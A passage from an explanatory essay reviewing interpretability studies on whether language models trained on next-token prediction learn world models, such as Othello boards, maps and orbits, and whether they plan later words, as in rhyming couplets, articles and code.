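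The network's most likely move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time after training on random games, and 5.17 per cent of the time after training on championship games. An untrained network chose an illegal move 93 per cent of the time. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another network without any game that began with one of the four possible opening moves. This excluded a quarter of the possible games, but the network's error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

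Li and colleagues then trained probes to say whether each square was empty, black or white. Guessing "empty" every time gives an error rate of about 47 per cent. The table shows the lowest error rate that they found in any layer:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

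A nonlinear probe is itself a small neural network, so it might have computed the board position from traces of the moves. But on the untrained network it did little better than the linear probe, which suggests that the network learned to represent the board during training.

### Changing the represented board

To find out whether the network used this representation, Li and colleagues edited it. They altered the internal activity until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour, then let the network finish its prediction. They compared its top choices with the legal moves on the edited board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. Across 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors. Its predictions without the edit averaged 2.68 errors when compared with the same legal moves.

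The edits also worked on another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, with an average of 0.06 errors. The network could not have memorised the right moves for these positions, because no game in its training data could have led to them.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler representation of the board in the network trained on random games. Earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white, whereas the network represents discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. A disc that stays black therefore alternates between "mine" and "yours" with each move. With these labels, a linear probe classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly.

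The simpler code also makes editing easier. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", the researchers added a fixed list of numbers to the activity at each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They could also erase a disc, with an average of 0.02 errors. Some parts of the network used information only from the current player's moves and others only from the opponent's, which fits the "mine" and "yours" code.

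Like the network that learned modular addition, the Othello network is a counterexample to premise 3. It was trained only to predict the next token, yet it learned to represent the board and to use that representation to choose its output. But Othello is an unusually favourable case, because the board position affects which tokens can come next at every step. A sentence about a city rarely depends on the city's exact location, so learning a map would improve a language model's predictions less.

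*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the test to seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. Yuan and Søgaard conclude that all seven learned both the game and the layout of the board, and that they represented the board with very similar features. The result therefore doesn't depend on one network, but it still comes only from models predicting Othello moves.

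### Place and time in a language model

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether models trained on ordinary text represent where places are. They gave Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta, the names of almost 40,000 places around the world. They trained a linear probe to read each place's latitude and longitude from the activity at the last token of its name. With the largest model, the probe accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in the locations of places it had not been trained on. The figure was 86 per cent for places in the United States, but 36 per cent for less famous places within New York City. Other probes could estimate when historical figures died and when songs, films and books came out.

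A probe could produce a rough map even if the model had none. Suppose the model represents only which country a place is in. The probe could learn the coordinates of each country from its training examples and put every French town in the middle of France.

To test this possibility, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training. They measured each place's error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Leaving the countries out raised this error from 0.07 to 0.16, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The probe tended to place the missing countries in roughly the right direction but the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents locations, and acknowledge that a finer set of categories could produce the same result.

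There is less evidence that the model uses the map. In one experiment, Gurnee and Tegmark fixed the activity of a single unit that tracked dates in a small Llama-2 model, then asked the model to complete a sentence giving the year of a song, film or book. Changing the unit's value changed the predicted decade. The model therefore passes the second test for one kind of date, but Gurnee and Tegmark say they have not shown that it has a broader world model and uses it to make inferences.

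Even an accurate map wouldn't fully answer the octopus argument, but it is the kind of structured knowledge that a text predictor cannot have if premise 3 is true.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Researchers at Anthropic tested how a language model combines two facts (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model could have remembered a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

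Lindsey and colleagues built a more interpretable copy of part of the model, made of features that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how these features affected one another. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". The model used this two-step method and a more direct path from Dallas to Austin at the same time.

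Because the copy is imperfect, the researchers checked the result by editing the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it give answers that weren't capitals. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

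This is good evidence that the model represents the state as an intermediate step and uses it to find the capital. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so the model did not get the new answer, Sacramento, by associating it with that word. The study was not designed to show how often Claude reasons this way. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose to present successful cases. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also gone through post-training, so the experiment can't show how much of the mechanism came from predicting text.

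### Why a legal next move is weak evidence

A predictor can seem to have learned the rules of a world when it has no information about the world's state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven vertical columns until all are full. A move is therefore legal unless its column is full.

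Suppose each column in Connect Four has room for 1,000 discs. A program that always gives each of the seven columns an equal probability will choose a legal move in more than 99 per cent of possible states. It would do almost perfectly on a test that checks only whether the next move is legal, even though it doesn't track where the discs are.

A predictor that never made a mistake about which tokens are possible would have fully captured the rules of the game. But a predictor can be almost perfect by this measure and still capture almost nothing about the game. Two different states always allow different continuations eventually, but the difference may not appear for thousands of moves. A legal next move is therefore stronger evidence that a predictor has captured the rules in Othello, where most moves are illegal, than in this version of Connect-4.

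Vafa and colleagues propose two stricter measures. The first checks whether a network allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. The second checks whether it distinguishes sequences that lead to different states, by finding continuations that are possible after one but not the other. Both test coherence without requiring researchers to look inside the network.

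### A map of Manhattan with impossible streets

To try these measures, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real New York taxi rides. Each route listed the starting point and destination, followed by directions such as north or east. The training data included only these lists, not the true map of Manhattan, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

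Each network learned from one of three kinds of route: shortest routes, routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly altered to imitate traffic, or random walks through the streets. All of the networks did very well on the usual tests. Almost every next turn they predicted was legal, and a probe could usually identify the current intersection. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of places.

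The stricter test gave a very different result. The table's third column gives the network's score for allowing the same continuations after two routes to the same place; a perfect map would score 1. For the last three columns, the researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal turn at random, as if the driver had met a roadblock. The destination was still reachable after every detour.

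| Training routes | Location read correctly | Same place, same continuations | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the routes a network produced. Their method used the real intersections and added a false street only when a route couldn't fit the true map. The map for the network trained on random walks still had streets that pointed in impossible directions and others that would need flyovers. The researchers then added random mistakes to correct routes at the network's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random mistakes made with a good map would not explain the result.

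The results also depend heavily on the training data. Every network had the same kind of objective, but those trained on efficient routes failed after a few detours, while the one trained on random walks still completed 74 per cent of its routes when three-quarters of its turns were replaced. Shortest routes contain very little information about what happens after a wrong turn.

Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the Othello networks of Li and colleagues. The network trained on random games did well on the new measures and kept playing almost perfectly after forced moves. The network trained on championship games usually failed to recognise when two openings led to the same board, and its play broke down as soon as the researchers forced moves. A network trained on next-token prediction can evidently learn a coherent model of the board, but it won't necessarily do so.

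### Orbits without Newton's law

The fourth test is whether a world model carries over to new tasks. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) bases its main experiment on the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets by treating their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained these orbits with laws of motion and gravity, which also apply to many other problems.

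The researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, giving it the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals. It learned to predict new positions extremely accurately, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which according to Newton is

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. If the network had learned Newtonian mechanics from the orbits, it should have needed few examples to learn this.

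When the researchers gave the model the true forces for 1 per cent of the positions in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on a larger set of solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, none of them close to Newton's. In one sample, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. By contrast, a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's formula every time.

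A light planet's mass is hard to infer from its orbit because it has almost no effect on the orbit. But in the search for a formula, the network was given two true forces from every orbit it was tested on. Since the masses don't change during an orbit, it only had to predict how the force changes with distance. The formula was still wrong when the researchers repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of more similar mass.

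Another objection is that the network might have learned Kepler's ellipses, a less general world model that is still enough to predict orbits. However, the network also did badly when Vafa and colleagues trained it on simple quantities calculated from the masses, positions and velocities. It often gave similar answers for very different situations and different answers for similar ones. The experiment shows that excellent prediction doesn't guarantee a model that carries over to new tasks. It can't rule out every world model because, as the researchers acknowledge, their method can only test for one that someone has specified in advance.

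### A partial model or a collection of rules?

Some researchers think that networks like these learn many separate rules of thumb that work in familiar situations. For example, an Othello network might learn that an empty corner next to an opponent's disc is often a legal move. Vafa and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that found such a "bag of heuristics", one in an Othello network and one in language models doing arithmetic. The other interpretation is that the networks learn a real but incomplete world model.

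A network may have both a model of the world and shortcuts that don't need all of it. Nanda and colleagues expected the Othello network to work out the board in its earlier layers and the legal moves in later ones. But from about the middle of the game, it often found all the legal moves before it had worked out the whole board, possibly because few empty squares are left and most of them are legal moves, so simpler rules are enough. Editing the represented board late in the game still changed the predicted moves to match, with an average of 0.11 errors. The network therefore seems to use both the board and shortcuts, much as Claude had two ways of getting from "Dallas" to the answer "Austin".

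The 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues hints at which parts of a board a network relies on. They trained their own Othello networks, then gave each board a random label of 0 or 1 and trained the networks further on 100 labelled examples. A network that organised what it learned around the board should give the same label to two sequences of moves that lead to the same position. The transformer did this no more consistently than one that had never learned Othello. All the networks also tended to treat different boards alike when those boards allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained a Mamba network to draw the board, it often got some discs wrong but still drew a board with the right legal moves.

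This is what the intermediate view of the training objective would lead us to expect. The information that matters most for predicting the next token has the most influence on later learning, even if a probe can find the rest. But the representation does carry over to some extent. The transformer learned other questions about the board much better if it had first learned to predict moves:

| New question about the board | Accuracy without earlier training | Accuracy after learning to predict moves |
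|---|---|---|
| Are there more black or white discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does black have more discs in the top or bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does black have more discs along the edge? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

These gains would be hard to explain if the network had learned only rules for choosing legal moves. On the random labels, the network had only 100 examples, and nothing about the board made one label more natural than another. A partial world model fits both results better than a complete model or no model.

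There is less evidence about coherence and transfer for large language models. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues tested eight of them on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough information for a single answer. But when two different sets of clues left exactly the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues could be added to each. On this test, where 1 is perfect, GPT-4 scored 0.21 and the other models scored between 0.08 and 0.53. These models are now old, and the result doesn't show whether they lacked a consistent representation of the seating or had one but failed to apply it to an unusual question.

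The 2025 study also tested OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Vafa and colleagues gave each model a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of them, without saying that those ten numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other times were poor. All three had been trained on a great deal of text about Newton's law, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and the researchers could not train the models further as they had their own network.

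The Dallas experiment suggests a more direct way to test coherence in a language model. Replacing Texas with California changed the capital that Claude named. If the model has a coherent representation of the United States, the same edit should also change its answers about the time zone, the neighbouring states and the nearest ocean.

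## Do models choose later words before writing earlier ones?

Replacing Texas with California changed the word that Claude was about to write. Planning would be harder, because the model would have to represent a word several words before writing it. Training on next-token prediction could teach this because, as Boris the Brave pointed out, the computation at an early token also feeds into the predictions of later ones. One group of researchers has measured how much difference this makes, and others have looked inside models for words chosen in advance.

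### How later tokens train earlier computation

Let ℓ₁, ℓ₂, …, ℓₙ be the losses at the *n* positions of a text. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write out how they train the computation at position *i*:

training signal for the computation at position *i* = ∇ᵢℓᵢ + ∇ᵢℓᵢ₊₁ + … + ∇ᵢℓₙ

Each term ∇ᵢℓⱼ describes how the loss at position *j* would change if the weights used at position *i* changed slightly. In a text of 64 tokens, the 64 terms where *j* = *i* concern the prediction of the next token, and the other 2,016 concern predictions of later tokens.

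Early computation could help later predictions in two ways, which Wu and colleagues call pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, a model computes something to help predict later tokens, even though it doesn't help predict the next one. With breadcrumbs, the information that best predicts the next token also helps predict later ones. For example, working out that "cats" is plural may help a model predict both the next word and a verb five words later.

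"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" introduces myopic training to distinguish two explanations. In pre-caching, a model computes information at one position because it will help at later ones. With breadcrumbs, the information a model computes to predict the next token also happens to help later. Under myopic training, later positions can still read the earlier activity, but their losses no longer adjust the computation that produced it. If a model does worse when trained this way, the difference shows how much it gains from pre-caching.

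They first tested this on an artificial task that rewards pre-caching. At each position, a small two-layer transformer receives a random number *x* and a switch. The right answer is *x* itself if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10*x*) for the previous ten numbers if it is on. The easy method is to compute and store sin(10*x*) for each number as it arrives, although that value never helps with the current answer. The alternative is to compute all ten sines at once when the switch is on, which is too much for one layer of this size.

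With normal training, the network learned the easy method. A probe could read the sine of the current number from the activity after the first layer, but not the sines of earlier numbers. The network learned this method even when the switch was on only 1 per cent of the time, which gave each sine about a 90 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰) of never being needed. The normally trained network had an error score of 0.096, compared with 1.10 after myopic training and 1.26 for always answering zero.

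### How much does ordinary text reward it?

Ordinary text gave a much smaller difference. Wu and colleagues trained the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, from scratch on passages of up to 64 tokens:

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Normal | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to the activity at earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowered the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model achieved 1.93 of that reduction, or 94 per cent. Most of what this small model gains from context therefore comes from breadcrumbs. The myopic model did better than the normal one at the beginning of a text, where it could use all its computation to predict the next token, but it soon did worse.

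Pre-caching seems to matter more in larger models. In the Pythia family of open models, the gap between normal and myopic training grew as model size increased from 70 million weights to 2.8 billion, the largest size tested. Wu and colleagues started with models that had already been through normal pretraining, so losses on later tokens had helped shape the myopic versions' starting weights. The experiment may therefore understate the gap.

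Pre-caching also differs from planning. Storing a sine for later does not involve choosing a later word. And a model could learn to plan without any pre-caching, because a good guess about a later word can help it predict the next one. People who write couplets often have a rhyme in mind when they begin a line, and the first few words reflect it. Suppose "like" is the fourth word in 60 per cent of lines ending in "rabbit" but only 10 per cent of lines ending in "habit". A predictor that can tell which ending is more likely will predict the fourth word better. So a small gain from pre-caching is not evidence that a model doesn't plan.

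### The carrot and the rabbit

The best-known evidence of planning comes from Lindsey and colleagues' study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model for a rhyming couplet and gave it the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

A model could write this line by improvising. It would choose words that make sense until it got near the end, then look for one that fits and rhymes with "grab it". Or it could choose "rabbit" first and write a line that leads there. The researchers expected the model to improvise.

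The researchers used the same method as in the Dallas experiment to trace which features led to the word "rabbit". Some of the most important features were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for words that rhyme with it, including "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then helped the model choose the last word.

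The researchers tested this by editing the original model at the line break. When they suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model wrote a line about "a powerful habit" instead. When they added a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem, it became much more likely to end the line with "green". The same edit at other tokens had no effect on the last word.

The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features activated others for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". With "rabbit" suppressed, the model dropped the comparison and wrote a line that suited "habit".

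To test this more widely, Lindsey and colleagues inserted "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the inserted word in 70 per cent of cases. After a first line about the moon's "gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". "Green" does not rhyme with "light", so the need to rhyme can't explain this ending. The earlier words in the line also lead up to "green", since meadows are often described that way.

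But the 70 per cent figure measures how often the model follows a plan that someone has inserted, not how often it makes one itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. They say their interpretable copy of the model may have missed them in the other half, or the model may not always plan. As in the Dallas experiment, post-training may also have contributed to the result.

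Even so, this is a counterexample to the claim that a system that outputs one token at a time can't choose a word in advance. Other researchers cannot repeat the experiment, because Anthropic has not released the model's weights. Four later studies looked for planning in open models.

### What counts as planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning. Forward planning requires an internal representation of a later word that causes the model to produce that word. Backward planning requires the same representation to cause the model to choose earlier words that lead to the later word.

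A model can meet the first condition without the second. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing this representation might stop it from writing "Austin". But it would write "is" whatever the capital was called, so it hasn't chosen "is" to prepare for "Austin".

A probe that predicts later words doesn't show that either condition holds. A model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is very easy to predict, but it has nothing to plan. In a more realistic test, Hanna and Ameisen gave several models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. For some models, a probe could predict fairly well from the end of the prompt which of four animals would appear. The researchers then replaced the activity at that point with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal.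 The models switched to that animal less than 10 per cent of the time. The probe had found information about the animal, but the models made little use of it at that point.

### "An" before "accountant"

The simplest tests of backward planning use grammar. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an" if the model is going to write "accountant", but "a" if it is going to write "bookkeeper". Hanna and Ameisen wrote 458 prompts like this and gave them to Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models. Qwen-3 14B, which has about 14 billion weights, chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it. The two smallest models, 0.6B and 1.7B, always chose "a".

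When Qwen-3 14B was about to write "an", features for "accountant" were active. Turning off such features made the model less likely to choose "an" where it was needed. Multiplying them by five in cases the model had got wrong made it much more likely to choose correctly, but multiplying random features did not help. Strengthening the relevant features also worked for Qwen-3 4B and 8B, so those models seem to have a weaker version of the same mechanism.

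There are simpler explanations, and Hanna and Ameisen tested two of them. The feature for "accountant" might directly raise the probability of "an". But when the researchers froze all the model's other features, changing the planning features had much less effect. Alternatively, the model might treat "an accountant" as a single long word. This can't easily explain another of their tasks, in which there were 5 dogs, 4 went away, and the model has to continue "Now there". It should write "is" because the number that follows is 1, and "is 1 dog" isn't plausibly a single word. Larger models got this right, whereas smaller ones worked out the number but wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog".

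The mechanism doesn't appear everywhere, though. On a similar test with the Spanish articles "el" and "la", Hanna and Ameisen found far fewer planning features, and editing them had little effect. Even Qwen-3 14B was much less reliable at choosing "la".

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, ran a related test on 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. They used pairs of nouns, such as "eye" and "heart", where one needs "an" and the other "a". For each pair, they calculated the average difference in a model's activity between questions that suggest one noun and questions that suggest the other. They then added this difference to the activity at the end of a new question, a method called steering. In all 23 models, steering changed both the noun in the answer and how often the model wrote "a" or "an" before it.

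### Planning in code

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) use a stricter test for planning. The model must have a feature whose direct effect on the output would be to make a particular later token one of the most likely. Suppressing that feature must change the next token, change at least one token between it and the planned one, and make the planned token disappear.

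They applied this test to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, as it wrote short Python programs. In one task, the program had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each. Python counts from zero, so the program refers to the second item with the number 1. When the model was about to write the comma after the list's name, eight tokens before the "1", a feature for "1" was already active. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, which was needed only if more instructions were going to follow, and the program no longer sorted by the second item.

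In another task, the model had to calculate tetrahedral numbers with the formula *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6. A feature for the "2" was active before the model wrote the formula's opening bracket. Without this feature, the model tried a different method and got the wrong answer.

Nainani and colleagues studied 60 tasks that the model could solve. They labelled 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and could not classify the other 36. Some cases were unclear because the later token already appeared in the prompt, so the model might just have been copying it. In others, suppressing the feature made the model write nonsense, which could mean the edit had damaged something else. The model also switched between planning and improvising within a single program.

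These figures come from the post-trained version of Gemma-2-2B. The base model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. It did plan in many of the cases the researchers examined, but sometimes for the wrong token. On the tetrahedral numbers, it had features for both the correct "2" and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues conclude that post-training improves planning but doesn't create it. The comparison includes only 13 planning tasks, and it puts the base model at a disadvantage because they were all tasks the post-trained model could already solve. Still, the base model's features are evidence that pretraining can teach some planning.

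### Rhyming couplets in open models

Nainani and colleagues also gave Gemma-2-2B the line about the carrot. It replied, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes about as well as Claude's line. The word "habit" came from features for its sound and features for compulsion, as in "had to grab". The features pointing to "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write it. The researchers found no feature that met their test for planning, so as far as their method can show, Gemma-2-2B improvised the rhyme.

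Hanna and Ameisen tested the Qwen-3 models on 985 opening lines. Qwen-3 14B wrote a second line with an exact rhyme about 60 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped the features for the rhyme's sound at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. This result meets the condition for forward planning.

To test for backward planning, they took two versions of the second line, one written by the normal model and one by the model steered towards the new rhyme, and removed the last word from each. They then had the steered model finish both. If it had written its own line to prepare for the new rhyme, it should have been more likely to produce that rhyme after its own line than after the normal model's. But it was about equally likely to produce the rhyme after either, so there was little sign of backward planning.

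The features Hanna and Ameisen traced suggest another way of writing a couplet. Near the end of the second line, features that detect the end of a line of poetry become active. They make the model attend to the end of the first line and copy information about its sound. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened these features early in the line, most of the models produced a rhyming word more than two tokens sooner than usual. When the features were suppressed, the larger models produced a rhyme less than 20 per cent of the time.

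In only a small minority of couplets, the researchers found something closer to planning, and it covered a phrase rather than a line. For example, a feature for "night" sometimes became active before the model had written "in the night". When the researchers strengthened features like this in ordinary stories, the models sometimes wrote whole phrases that led to the word, and larger models did so more often.

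### Steering 23 models towards a rhyme

Maar and colleagues reached a much more positive conclusion. They used ten groups of rhyming words and 105 first lines for each group. To steer from one rhyme to another, they again added the average difference in activity, either at the last word of the first line or at the line break. Steering at the last word worked in all 23 models, and in most of them it produced the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed correctly without steering.

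Steering also changed the rest of the line. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words that rhyme with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

The test for backward planning was to delete the couplet's first line and the last word of its second, then ask the model to supply that word again. Without the first line to rhyme with, the model should recover the original word only if the rest of the second line leads to it. For example, if a model had planned to end a line with "trick", it should write "trick" after "And stood for years, enduring every" more often than chance. All 23 models produced the original rhyme more often than chance. The results were similar for lines written while the models were steered towards a different rhyme.

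Maar and colleagues call this kind of planning universal and say it appears in models with only 1 billion weights, but it was weaker in small models. Steering at the line break, where Claude seems to store its planned words, had a clear effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

### Where the models use the rhyme

In *Where's the Plan?*, Nicole Ma and Nick Rui studied activity at the line break more closely, using Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model from each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme much better from this activity than from activity at the first word of the second line. This difference tended to grow with model size. In ordinary text, a probe predicting a word eight tokens ahead did no better than a prediction based only on how common each word was.

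They then tested whether the models used this information. Suppose one first line ends in "fright" and another in "fear". The researchers copied the activity at one position from the second prompt into the first, and checked whether the model now rhymed with "fear". The table shows how often this worked when they replaced the activity in every layer at that position, using five pairs of prompts and 20 attempts for each pair:

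| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3 27B clearly used the information at the line break. Its early layers relied on the last word of the first line, but from around layer 30 it relied on the line break instead. Replacing the activity at the line break in layer 33 alone changed the rhyme 63 per cent of the time.

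Ma and Rui traced this change to five attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information between positions. These heads carried the rhyme from the last word to the line break, and changing only what they copied had about 90 per cent of the effect of the best single-layer replacement.

The exact percentages are uncertain because the experiment used only five pairs of prompts, but a second experiment with steering and many more prompts gave the same overall result. Because the prompts already included the first few words of the second line, the experiment shows where the model gets its rhyme, but not whether it would have opened the line differently to reach a different rhyme.

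### Why the studies seem to disagree

Reading only the conclusions, one might think that planning is universal, rare or limited to a few large models. Most of this disagreement comes from the different tests:

| Study | What the researchers changed | What counted as planning | Result on couplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Features for particular words at the line break | The last word changes, and so do the words before it | Claude 3.5 Haiku plans, at least in some poems |
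| Nainani and colleagues | Features for particular words at any earlier token | The next word, a word in between and the planned word all change | Gemma-2-2B improvises |
| Maar and colleagues | The rhyme's sound, at the last word or the line break | The rhyme changes, and the rest of the line leads to it more often than chance | All 23 models plan |
| Hanna and Ameisen | The rhyme's sound, at the end of the first line | The rhyme changes, and the new line prepares for it better than the old one | Larger Qwen-3 models plan forwards, but hardly backwards |
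| Ma and Rui | All the activity at the last word or the line break | Changing the line break changes the rhyme | Only Gemma-3 27B plans there |

Keeping track of a sound is different from planning a word. A model that stores the sound of "grab it" at the end of the first line has the information it needs to make a rhyme, but it may not have chosen the rhyming word. Nainani and colleagues looked for a representation of the word itself, whereas Maar and colleagues changed the sound.

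The position of the edit also matters. Steering at the last word of the first line may show only that the model looks back at that word later, when it produces the rhyme. If someone changed "fright" to "fear" at the end of a written first line, a person improvising the second line would look back, see "fear" and rhyme with that, even though they had planned nothing in advance. Hanna and Ameisen found features that trigger this kind of looking back, and the results from Ma and Rui suggest that most open models rely on the last word throughout.

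The second test by Maar and colleagues partly answers this objection. If a model used the end of the first line only when it was about to write the rhyme, the rest of the second line should not lead to the rhyme more often than chance. But a few words could be enough to produce a result above chance. A line with "in the" before its last word makes "night" more likely, even if the model didn't use the rhyme until it was about to write that phrase. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they mostly affect the output towards the end of the second line. This fits planning a few words ahead better than planning a whole line.

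The two tests for backward planning also differ in sensitivity. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it finished each line, so it already had information about which rhyme to use. This may have hidden a small benefit from the words before the rhyme. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so their test could detect even a slight push towards the right rhyme. Both results could be correct if the models plan backwards a little.

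The line-break test is also imperfect. Maar and colleagues point out that information can flow directly from the last word of the first line to the second line. A model could use that information to plan without storing anything at the line break. In Claude, the line break seems to hold a chosen word, but Ma and Rui did not show this for Gemma-3 27B, where it might hold only the sound that the rhyme needs.

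### How far ahead, and in which models

Planning one or two words ahead has the widest support. Two studies using different methods found that models choose an article or a verb to suit the word that follows. Planning about eight tokens ahead is well supported in particular cases, including Claude's couplet and the sorting program. None of these studies tests whether a model chooses the end of a paragraph or a story before writing the beginning.

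Larger models usually plan better than smaller ones in the same family, but size isn't the only factor. Steering at the line break worked in Gemma2 9B, while replacing the activity there had almost no effect in Llama-3.1 70B. Ma and Rui don't know what makes Gemma-3 27B different. The studies didn't cover the most capable models of 2026, so they can't show how far ahead those models plan.

Models don't seem to use a single planning mechanism for every task. In Gemma2 9B, the attention heads that carry information about rhymes contribute little when the model answers questions. Hanna and Ameisen think that models learn to plan for some tasks before others, starting with common ones where planning lowers the loss most. This would explain why Qwen-3 14B prepares for the word "accountant" but not for the end of a couplet.

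Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that teacher forcing weakens the pressure to plan, an idea they credit to Bachmann and Nagarajan, whose path-finding problem was an extreme case. Suppose the true text reads "is an accountant" and the model gives "an" a probability of only 0.1, for a loss of 2.30 on that token. The model then receives the true "an", which makes "accountant" easy to predict, so its failure to plan adds no further loss. They expect models to face more pressure to plan if developers train them with reinforcement learning on the models' own text, where a wrong "a" stays in place.

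They didn't test this explanation. It fits Maar and colleagues' finding that post-trained models scored higher than their base versions on most measures of planning. But post-training also makes models better at following an instruction to write a couplet, which could raise the scores without changing how the models plan. Maar and colleagues also found signs of planning in the base models, so next-token prediction puts at least some pressure on models to plan, though it may be weak.

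### An experiment that could decide

In most of these experiments, the edit stays in place while the model writes the whole second line, so it would affect both a model that plans and one that only looks back when it reaches the end. Researchers could distinguish the two with a temporary edit. They would change the rhyme at the end of the first line while the model writes the first half of the second, then restore the original activity before it writes the rest.

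If the edit is made only for the first half of the line, a model that looks back for a rhyme only when it needs one should show no preparation for the new rhyme in that half, and should end the line with the original one. If the model plans, the first half should lead towards the new rhyme. The researchers could test for this preparation by giving the half-line to another model that hasn't seen the first line and measuring whether the new rhyme has become more likely. They could also make the edit only for the second half. A model that looks back would then switch rhymes as easily as usual, while a model that plans would have to finish a line it had begun for a different word.

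Switching a model's planned word to another with the same rhyme, such as "rabbit" to "habit", would show whether the model had chosen a word or only stored a sound. Lindsey and colleagues made this kind of edit in Claude, but the studies that steered open models on couplets mostly switched between different rhymes. Ma and Rui also ask whether Gemma-3 27B normally uses the information at the line break or only responds to it when researchers insert something new. Erasing the information without replacing it would help to answer this. Testing the base version of each model as well would show how much of this planning comes from pretraining alone.

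## Does writing one token at a time rule out long tasks?

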